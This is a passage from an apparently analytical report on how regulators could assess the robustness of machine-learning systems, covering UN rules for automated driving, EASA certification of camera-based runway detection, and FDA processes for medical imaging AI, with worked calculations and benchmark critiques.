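Supporters of the UN approach argue that fixed tests age quickly and cannot suit every ODD. In its comments on the draft GTR, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators favoured performance-based over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research there, welcomed rules that do not favour a particular technology or use.

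Fog provides a good argument for safety cases. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from about 62 km/h if it detects pedestrians 30 metres away, but only from about 41 km/h if it detects them at 15 metres. A legal minimum detection range of 30 metres would keep a car with the shorter range off the road even if it never drove faster than 30 km/h in fog. How well a car must detect pedestrians depends on how it drives, and a safety case can take both into account.

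Critics reply that authorities cannot compare one safety case with another, and that the public bears the risk if an assessor accepts a weak one. Mutual recognition strengthens this objection, because an approval granted in one country under Regulation No. 185 is valid in others whose authorities might have judged the evidence differently. The regulation's text leaves room for such differences. In a September 2026 paper, Britain found that some requirements lack provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement.

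Governments have set up two bodies that may narrow the gap. A workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets authorities exchange experience and interpretations until November 2028. A second drafting group starts work in The Hague on 7 December and must deliver its amendments by January 2029. Its topics include safety cases, system updates and end-to-end AI.

The critics seem right about comparison, but comparison does not require a pass mark. Authorities could ask every applicant to report test conditions and results for the same few tests, and then question any poor results. The slow car's manufacturer could easily justify its 15-metre detection range, but the manufacturer of a car with the same range and a top speed of 100 km/h could not.

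### National additions

Britain is combining the UN rules with its own. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN text to shape the technical requirements for approval, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds authorisation, licensing and supervision in use. The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is almost the same as the UN's, so Britain faces the same difficulty in making it measurable.

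China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is collecting comments until the end of July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases. American regulators could use the GTR as a model, but it does not by itself oblige any American manufacturer to write a safety case.

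### Evidence from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform in use and report significant safety events to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), safety assessment of automated vehicles in use was still a concept in April 2026 and not yet in operation.

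Waiting for crashes is a slow way to find a weakness. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive 200 kilometres a day, 2% of that distance towards a low sun, and that glare causes a dangerous error once every two million kilometres of such driving. The fleet covers 4,000 kilometres a day in those conditions, so the first error takes 500 days on average. By then the company may have replaced the software several times.

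Regulators therefore also want indicators that give earlier warning. The European Commission tested several on SHRP2, a US dataset of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For separating crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUROC of 0.883 (0.5 is chance), and the estimated time to a collision had an AUROC of 0.832.

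Both indicators depend on knowing where other road users are. An automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record how close it came to hitting them, so the worst perception errors could be missing from its safety statistics. Manufacturers can reduce this problem by checking the camera against lidar, or by running a larger network over stored recordings. Crash reports remain important because they do not depend on what the car perceived.

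Such reports prompted the American regulator NHTSA to begin investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software in October 2024. Cars using the software had crashed four times after entering areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, an ability closer to OOD detection than to robustness.

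The American track test for emergency braking excludes fog and driving into a low sun, so a car could pass it with the weakness under investigation. Calculating a failure rate from the four crashes would also require the distance driven in such conditions, but the crashes were enough for the regulator to identify which conditions to examine. The software requires a human supervisor, so it would fall outside Regulation No. 185. A manufacturer that wanted approval for a driverless version would have to address sun glare in its safety case beforehand, because the hazard is foreseeable.

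## Runway detection and the certification of aircraft

UN Regulation No. 185 sets no numerical level of safety for automated driving, but aviation has used numerical safety targets for decades. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Camera-based runway detection during landing is a useful example of what meeting this limit would require of learned perception, because researchers have published the images, the ODD and several monitors for it.

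The system usually works in three steps. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the runway's corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry then gives the aircraft's position relative to the corners.

### The LARD datasets

The first version of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), from 2023, combined synthetic images from Google Earth with hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. It covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends the dataset to 260 of the world's busiest airports. The new version has about 110,000 images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

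The core of the ODD is an approach cone. The aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway, within 3° of its centreline, and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. It may roll by up to 30° at the far end of the cone but only 10° at the near end. The runway must have the painted stripes that mark its threshold, and the weather must be clear. Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather restriction because some of their sources cannot show night or bad weather.

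The images show each runway from ten random positions in each of three distance bands, with the same positions rendered in each source. All positions within the limits were equally likely, whereas real aircraft cluster around the standard descent path. A score on these images therefore doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail in service. The software can also render recorded flight paths, which would give a closer estimate.

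Half of the airports are for training and half for testing. Otherwise, a network could recognise a test runway by buildings it had seen beside it in training.

### Good scores on generated images

A detector trained on runways inside the ODD reached an average precision of 0.967 when a predicted box had to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box to count as correct, and 0.812 when the threshold was 0.75. Distant runways probably explain much of the difference. In these images, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 7 pixels from 6,000 metres away. If the predicted box is two pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 5/9, or 0.56, which meets the 0.5 threshold but not the 0.75 one.

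At an airport with several runways, the image may also show one whose cone the aircraft has narrowly missed. Ordinary average precision would count a correct box around it as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added a more lenient score, which counts whichever of these borderline runways J give the best result:

e-mAP = max over J of mAP(runways inside the ODD, plus J)

This makes models easier to compare, because their scores no longer depend on how they treat borderline cases. It would make a poor acceptance criterion, because the scoring software determines the correct answers after the detector has produced its output, and a box around the parallel runway may be the error that a safety case has to exclude.

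The detector's performance also depends on the source of its training images. A network trained only on X-Plane images did well on those and poorly on all the others. Networks trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both lay satellite pictures over the terrain, did fairly well on each other's images. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

A real camera is in effect a sixth source of images, with its own lens, vibration and dirt. Bougacha and colleagues report no detection scores on real footage, so how large the gap is between generated and real images remains unknown. The X-Plane result is a reason not to assume the gap is small.

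### Three checks during the landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of check on the first version of LARD.

- The **ODD check** compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors can supply, with the limits of the approach cone. It does not use the image.
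- The **OOD check** computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images.
- The **model-scope check** concerns the network's own competence. The researchers recorded the values in a late layer of the network whenever it detected a training runway correctly, and enclosed these values in a set of boxes. The check rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

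The first two checks can run before the network does, but the third needs the network's output. Only 64% of LARD's own training images were inside the ODD, and the researchers discarded the rest.

A small detector made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. The test required an IoU of 0.7. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

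| Checks in use | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the checks complement one another, since together they catch about half of the errors. However, the three checks reject 41% of the images, and the detector is still wrong on almost 18% of those that remain. The ODD check rejects about a fifth of the images and catches 4.6 percentage points of error, while rejecting a fifth at random would have caught 4.1. The OOD check is no better by this measure. Only the model-scope check clearly beats chance, catching 4.0 points where random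 rejection would have caught 2.1.

This is a little unfair to the ODD check, which is meant to keep the system inside its specification even where the network is right. The OOD check is also meant for stranger images than these, so the researchers added five of the ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities. In the thickest fog, the detector's error rate rose to 29.3%, and the OOD check let through errors on only 1.2% of images. But it also rejected most of the correct answers, and these rejected answers made up 66.6% of all images. Under the two stronger levels of noise, it rejected every image and so let no errors through. Medium frosted-glass blur hardly triggered it. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of those images, and the check let through errors on 32.7%.

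Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejection under such corruptions because the corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for this ODD, which excludes fog, but a system meant to help pilots land in fog could not use a check that switches it off in fog. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the checks leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### Monitoring what the network represents

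In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried this internal monitoring on a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They trained the network on four of the five sources in LARD 2.0.

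The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. Single numbers in such a description rarely mean anything by themselves, so the researchers computed 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, and expressed each patch as a combination of at most eight. They then measured how often each atom occurs in each image source:

variation = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates

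An atom with low variation occurs about equally often in all four sources, so it probably reflects something they share, such as runway edges. An atom with high variation probably reflects the style of one source. The researchers call atoms with below-median variation "contentful", so half of the atoms are contentful by definition.

The part of the network that computes the corner positions placed about 82% of its weight on contentful atoms. This share did not distinguish a good network from a worse one, although it is the kind of evidence a certification reviewer would like to see. A second network, trained without pretraining on other images, had a share of 80% but a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The difference matters because an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

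For use in flight, Valentin and colleagues built a simple classifier that uses the atoms present to classify the network's prediction as trustworthy or not. It needed only 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96. However, the untrustworthy examples were crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the test shows that the classifier can detect missing corners. The test did not include the more dangerous case, in which the runway is visible but the network misplaces its corners.

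### How severity sets the target

Aircraft engineers determine how rare a failure has to be from its consequences. EASA's usual figures for large aeroplanes come from AMC 25.1309.

| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work, reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C |
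| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software. They normally assign no failure probability to conventional software, because it does not wear out. Instead, they trace each line of code to a requirement and rely on a disciplined development process. This approach suits neural networks poorly, because engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements and expect the network to give some wrong answers. They therefore include its error rate in the calculation, much as they would the failure rate of a physical part.

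Testing cannot establish the strictest rate directly. The rule used for SMIRK would require three billion flight hours without a failure. Airlines make about forty million flights a year, so if the average flight lasts two hours, that is almost 40 years of the world's commercial flying with an unchanged neural network. An image test provides much weaker evidence. The test half of LARD 2.0 has roughly 490 runways. If a detector succeeded on all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of runways it cannot handle would be about 0.6%, even if the runways were a random sample.

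For some networks, engineers can check every case instead of a sample. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice. They checked every entry and stored the ones the network got wrong in a small separate table, which held at most 3% of the entries in the best designs. Together, the network and the small table reproduce the original table exactly. Engineers cannot check every image in runway detection, because there is no table of right answers and the number of possible images of LARD's size has more than seven million digits.

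### What the network itself has to achieve

The target applies to the failure of the aircraft's function, so the network does not have to meet it alone. Suppose the camera system gives a dangerously wrong position in 1 in 10,000 landings, and an independent check against radio guidance misses 1 in 100,000 of these errors. Both then fail together in 1 in a billion landings.

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in 1,000 of the camera system's errors has a cause that also makes the check fail, such as a wrong runway coordinate in a database that both use, the combined rate is at least one in 10 million landings, a hundred times higher. Two cameras with differently trained networks are a poor choice for the same reason, since haze affects both. OOD tests could help here, because running both networks on the same corrupted images would show how often they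 fail together, which can't be worked out from their separate scores.

Filtering over time also helps. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft takes about 80 seconds to fly through LARD's approach cone, during which a camera could take hundreds of images. A tracking program can discard a position that jumps 300 metres between consecutive images, because no aircraft moves like that. It cannot correct an error that persists for the whole approach, such as one caused by unusual markings. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, treats filtering, OOD detection and the division of assurance levels between the network and other components as parts of one safety assessment.

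The third option is to begin with less critical functions. If the system only highlights the runway on a display while the pilots land by other means, losing the highlight might count as a minor failure. A misleading highlight could be worse than none, so it needs a separate assessment. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance processes up to level C, for example to classify runway signs, but consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

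### What European regulators propose

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presents them as a response to the AI Act, which applies to aircraft only through aviation law. The public comment period ended in March 2026, and in September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds advanced automation and more AI techniques.

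Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA on the main requirements. An organisation has to define the operational domain of its system and show that the training, validation and test data accurately represent that domain. The datasets must be independent of one another and traceable to their origin. EASA would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits and considers systems unsuitable for safety functions if nobody can follow their reasoning.

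In its concept paper, EASA asks for both stability under regular inputs and robustness under adverse ones. A slightly different view of the same runway, for example, should not change a stable model's output much. ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both properties, so a certificate of robustness under an ISO standard may cover either or both.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Neither the suggested questions nor the published summaries of the proposal name a dataset or a pass mark. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for setting objectives without giving regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

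### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for such methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried them on transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The results, reported in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), suggest that no single tool is enough to measure compliance.

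The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence data representativeness, including the design of the ODD and the development process. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. It still recommends using several methods together, because they give structure to an expert's assessment.

The project also tested mathematical bounds on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its test data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, the kind used to detect runways. Most formal proofs of robustness hold only for small changes to a single input. For example, a proof that a little noise cannot move the box around a runway in one image does not extend to images of other runways.

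The consortium treats benchmarking as a first step in building confidence and suggests that such methods may suit low-criticality applications, because they show only a system's external behaviour. This broadly fits the arithmetic above, since a test with a few thousand independent trials can support a target of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in a billion.

### A benchmark as an acceptable means of compliance

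The notice includes acceptable means of compliance as well as requirements, as its title in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* shows. A benchmark could enter European aviation law through these means of compliance. If EASA named a runway test as an acceptable means of showing robustness, authorities would presume that applicants who followed it complied.

LARD 2.0 is not ready for this role. Its test airports are public, so a developer can train on them, and it has no bad-weather images and no pass mark. Its labels also depend on software. Different sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so Bougacha and colleagues trained another network on 500 hand-labelled images to find the threshold corners from above. EASA argues in its September paper that an AI tool should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification. By that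 standard, the corner-finding network would probably need to be qualified unless someone independently checked its results.

It might be better for EASA to recognise a test method instead of a particular set of images. An acceptable means of compliance could specify how to sample the approach cone, separate training airports from test airports and report results by distance. Each applicant would then supply images from its own camera.

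LARD's separation of training and test airports may be unnecessarily strict for some systems. Runways, unlike pedestrians, can be listed, so a manufacturer could restrict its system to 200 named runways and train on all of them. The system would then not need to handle unfamiliar airports, but it would need to handle new paint, snow at the edges and construction work on those 200 runways, which LARD's split does not test.

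EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies behind many aviation standards, are jointly developing a standard for certifying machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, that could fill some of these gaps. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, described it as forthcoming in August 2026. It is a process standard, so it is more likely to govern how an applicant justifies a test than to specify one. EASA would also have to recognise it before applicants could use it as an acceptable means of compliance.

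### Frozen configurations and retrained models

An aircraft's approval applies to a specific configuration, including the exact version of its software. For a neural network, the configuration includes the weights, the code that runs them and the computer in the aircraft. In its statements in Halldale, EASA rules out learning during operation in certified environments. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. Monitoring in service shows whether performance is declining.

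Under Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Otherwise it is major. EASA generally approves major changes itself, while approved design organisations can approve minor ones. With conventional software, engineers identify which parts a change affects and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so engineers cannot treat any part of it as unaffected.

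An updated network can have a better average score and still fail on runways that the old one handled correctly. Suppose that the old network fails on 15 of 490 test runways and the new one on only 10, but that the old one handled 8 of those 10 correctly. Rerunning a fixed benchmark would reveal such regressions, but Cima and colleagues warn that uncontrolled reuse of test data can invalidate performance guarantees.

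Retraining the network would create different amounts of work for the three runtime checks. The ODD check consists of rules about position and attitude, so it stays valid as long as the cone does. The OOD check needs new limits if the training images have changed. The model-scope check and Valentin and colleagues' 34 atoms both depend on values inside the old network, so engineers would have to rebuild and reverify either monitor after every retraining.

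## Medical imaging software and the United States Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, makers of medical imaging software can agree some changes to it in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. An aircraft's approval, by contrast, applies to one exact version of its software. The FDA also assesses some test tools separately from the devices tested with them. A manufacturer could therefore name a robustness benchmark in its plan for future updates, or the benchmark's developers could ask the FDA to qualify it as a test tool.

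### From one hospital to another

In medical imaging, distribution shift usually comes from moving software to another hospital. Laboratories differ in how they slice, stain and scan tissue for pathologists to examine on a screen, and radiology departments use different scanners and settings. The patients may also differ in age, or in how many of them have the disease.

A network can learn to treat the effects of a hospital's practices as signs of disease. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives the example of training data in which one hospital supplies mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign tissue. The network can then score well by recognising the first hospital's stain colours, which don't indicate whether tissue from a third hospital is malignant.

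*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for natural shifts, tests this problem with Camelyon17-WILDS. The dataset contains 50 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 small patches. The network decides whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Developers train it on data from three hospitals, choose their settings on the fourth and test it on the fifth. *WILDS* trained the same network ten times from different random starts.

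| Test patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten trainings |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Results at the fifth hospital vary widely between trained networks, so a result for one is poor evidence for the next, even if the developers change only the random seed. Three training methods designed for such shifts did no better than ordinary training at that hospital.

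To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, the team moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half of the gap, so unfamiliarity probably explains much of the drop.

The size of the drop is less certain. The patches for the three training hospitals came from the same slides as the training data, so 93.2% doesn't measure performance on new patients there, and some of the drop may be due to new patients instead of a new hospital. The team also chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so they are far weaker evidence than the same number of independent patches would be.

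*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the experiment with the same network design and reported 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. The drop in accuracy is therefore reproducible, but the design dates from 2016, so the result shows little about current models.

### PathoROB and its critics

Many developers now train a small classifier on the output of a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides that turns each tissue image into a list of numbers. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the PathoROB benchmark to test whether these numbers reflect the tissue or the hospital that produced the slide. PathoROB covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*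 (2026).

For each image, the tester finds the images with the most similar numbers. SO is how many of these neighbours show the same class but come from another hospital, and OS is how many show another class but come from the same hospital. With both counts added up over all images,

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose the 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour image are eight tumour images from its own hospital, two tumour images from elsewhere and one normal image from its own hospital. The first eight do not count. The two tumour images from elsewhere add two to SO, and the normal image adds one to OS. An index of 1 would mean that no image had a neighbour of the wrong class from its own hospital.

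*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the index. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the numbers for hospital differences did not eliminate the performance drops between centres. An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced classification errors to images of other classes from the same hospital, the confusion that the index measures.

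Grisi and colleagues object that the index ignores every image with neither kind of neighbour nearby. In PathoROB's lymph-node data, only 10 to 46% of images counted, depending on the model, so the comparison used different images for different models. Their own measure widens the search around each image to include several images of each kind, then compares the average distances. All 20 models had some images that lay closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to matching tissue from another hospital. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

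Scores on the original index are rising quickly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports fine-tuning seven models on images of matching tissue that laboratories had stained and scanned differently. The table shows four of these models, with Grisi and colleagues' results for the original versions in the last column.

| Model | Index before | Index after | Lymph-node images no closer to the right tissue than to the wrong one |
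|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 93.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 37.0% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 31.5% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 12.9% |

The researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each adjusted model to keep, so the public test became part of development and the new scores are probably a little too high. The improvement is still real, since the adjusted models also became better at matching tissue across two scanners kept out of training, from 75–98% correct to at least 99%.

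For several models, though, calibration became worse: their confidence scores matched how often they were right less closely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* also cites an experiment in which different scanners digitised the same slides, and calibration shifted while the AUROC stayed largely stable. Suppose software flags slides that score above 0.5, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1. The slides stay in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the software no longer flags a cancer that used to score 0.55.

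PathoROB's index does not count missed cancers. On the lymph-node images, Grisi and colleagues could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with 93 to 99% accuracy using each of the pathology models, including the least robust ones. A good index is therefore evidence that a manufacturer has reduced one cause of failure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that mid-sized models withstood eleven kinds of artificial change about as well as larger ones, so model size is a poor substitute for such tests.

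### Missed cancers, false alarms and prevalence

A missed cancer can delay treatment until it is too late, while a false alarm can lead to anxiety, further tests and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged patient has cancer, which also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

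chance of cancer if flagged = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here is an invented program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, used on 10,000 patients in each of two settings.

| | Screening, 1% have cancer | Referred patients, 20% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 200 |
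| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Chance of cancer if flagged | 15% | 82% |
| Chance of cancer if cleared | 0.1% | 2.6% |

In screening, about 85% of the alarms are false. Among referred patients, most alarms are correct, but a negative result is much more likely to be wrong than in screening. On a benchmark such as Camelyon17-WILDS, where half of the examples contain tumour, 95% of the same program's alarms would be correct, but that figure would not apply in either clinic. The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, although referred patients may have larger tumours that are easier to find.

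In many uses a clinician sees the software's output and may catch its errors. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives this as a reason why software for professionals may carry less risk than software for patients. But a clinician can also accept the software's errors. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and a pathologist reading alone would miss 10% of those. If the pathologist examines every slide independently and never dismisses a correct alarm, together they miss 1% of cancers. If the pathologist instead accepts the software's answer for half of the cancers it missed and examines the rest independently, they miss 10% × (50% + 50% × 10%), or 5.5%. Testing the software alone would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

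False alarms can weaken this protection too. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* for a set of heart-rhythm recordings notes that up to 90% of hospital alarms for lethal rhythms are false, which can lead to "alarm fatigue" among nurses.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update its software without a new application for each change. The manufacturer submits the plan with its first application for authorisation, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts. A hypothetical plan for a program that finds cancer in lymph nodes might contain the following:

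| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Support one more scanner model, and retrain the network once a year on new slides |
| Method for developing, testing and introducing them | Test on 300 slides with cancer and 1,000 without, from five hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Assessment of their impact | The new version may find more cancers on the new scanner but lose some on the old one, so the test includes both |

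The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria for the test method beforehand. For example, the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity must be at least 90%. If a new version detects 285 of the 300 cancers, the bound is about 92% and the version passes. If the version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

That total could hide poor sensitivity at one hospital. If each hospital contributes 60 cancers and a version finds 54 of those from one hospital, its measured sensitivity there is 90%, but the lower bound is only about 81%. A manufacturer needs many more slides to support a claim about each hospital than to support a claim about the average.

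The FDA issued its first final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considered it close to the earlier draft, except that it covers all AI and not only machine learning. The August 2025 version replaced it and applies to all three main routes to the American market: 510(k) clearance, for devices equivalent to one already on sale; De Novo, for new kinds of device with limited risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. The new version also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

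One plan already covers new scanners, a typical source of shift. PathAI's AISight Dx, which pathologists use to view slides, can add new scanners after validation without another FDA review, according to Innolitics' *K243391 · PathAI, Inc*. The program displays images and does not make diagnoses, so a new scanner is less of a problem than it would be for a cancer detector.

A robustness benchmark would fit well into the test method of such a plan because the manufacturer could run it on every version, as long as the developers do not tune the next version to the failures. However, a plan covers only the changes it describes. A plan that names two scanners does not cover a third, and camera makers and laboratories can introduce equipment that nobody anticipated.

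### Qualifying a test tool

The FDA qualifies a test tool once through its Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme, so that manufacturers need not defend it in every application. The current guidance, *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), requires a "context of use", which states what the tool measures, who uses it, at which stage and within which limits. FDA reviewers still judge the device on all the evidence, and manufacturers may use another test.

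The process has two phases and no fee. The applicant first proposes a context of use, a plan for collecting evidence and the criteria the tool must meet. For promising proposals, the FDA aims to answer within about 90 days. The applicant then collects the evidence, and the FDA compares it with the criteria. If the tool doesn't meet them, the FDA can reject it or recommend a narrower context of use.

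The closest precedent for a robustness benchmark is the Lethal Arrhythmia Database of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which the FDA qualified in March 2024. It contains heart and other signals, rather than images, from 5,319 intensive-care patients, and is used to test software that raises an alarm for three deadly heart rhythms. Manufacturers never see the recordings. They send their software to UCSF, which runs it and reports sensitivity and false alarms for each rhythm, also broken down by age, gender and type of unit.

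The labelling was thorough, but it can still miss events that the existing software overlooked. That software proposed possible events of the most common rhythm, and three nurse scientists reviewed each one independently. If they disagreed, a fourth reviewed it, followed by a team of two engineers and a cardiologist. From a random sample, UCSF estimated that fewer than 400 events were omitted, compared with 6,568 that were labelled. If a better program detected one of the omitted events, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

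The tool has no pass mark, and the FDA warns that the tool's report may not be sufficient evidence, particularly for new technology such as machine learning. All the patients come from one medical centre, so the database cannot show how an alarm performs at another hospital. The database contains only 22 patients with the rarest rhythm. Even if a program detected every event in all 22, the 95% upper bound on the share of such patients in whom it would miss an event would be about 13%.

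### Whether a robustness benchmark could qualify

In principle, the FDA could qualify a standardised robustness test as a tool. A university, a company, a consortium or a government body may apply, and the FDA favours tools that address serious diseases and that several manufacturers can use. A consortium of hospitals would be a good applicant because it could supply slides from many laboratories and keep them hidden, as UCSF does.

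PathoROB and Camelyon17-WILDS would be difficult to qualify for this purpose as they stand, because both are public and PathoROB evaluates a component instead of the complete device. The FDA also wants evidence of how closely a tool's measurement relates to the outcome of interest. For a robustness benchmark, that outcome would be the drop in sensitivity at hospitals outside the benchmark.

Suppose the consortium runs 20 existing programs on its benchmark and then at ten other hospitals. Its acceptance criterion might be that the benchmark predicts each program's sensitivity to within three percentage points at nine of the ten. With 100 cancers per hospital and a true sensitivity of 90%, chance alone could move the measured value by about six points, so the study couldn't show whether the criterion was met. About 400 cancers per hospital would reduce this to three points, and a convincing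 study would need more. The context of use might then read:

The tool measures the sensitivity and specificity of software that detects breast cancer metastases in stained lymph-node slides from adults, separately for each listed hospital and scanner. An independent laboratory runs the software. Manufacturers may use the results as non-clinical evidence in an application or when testing planned changes. The results do not apply to other tissue or unlisted scanners, do not give the probability that a flagged patient has cancer, and do not replace a study involving clinicians.

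Such a limited statement may disappoint developers who want a general certificate of robustness, but a broader statement would require evidence for every tissue and scanner it covered.

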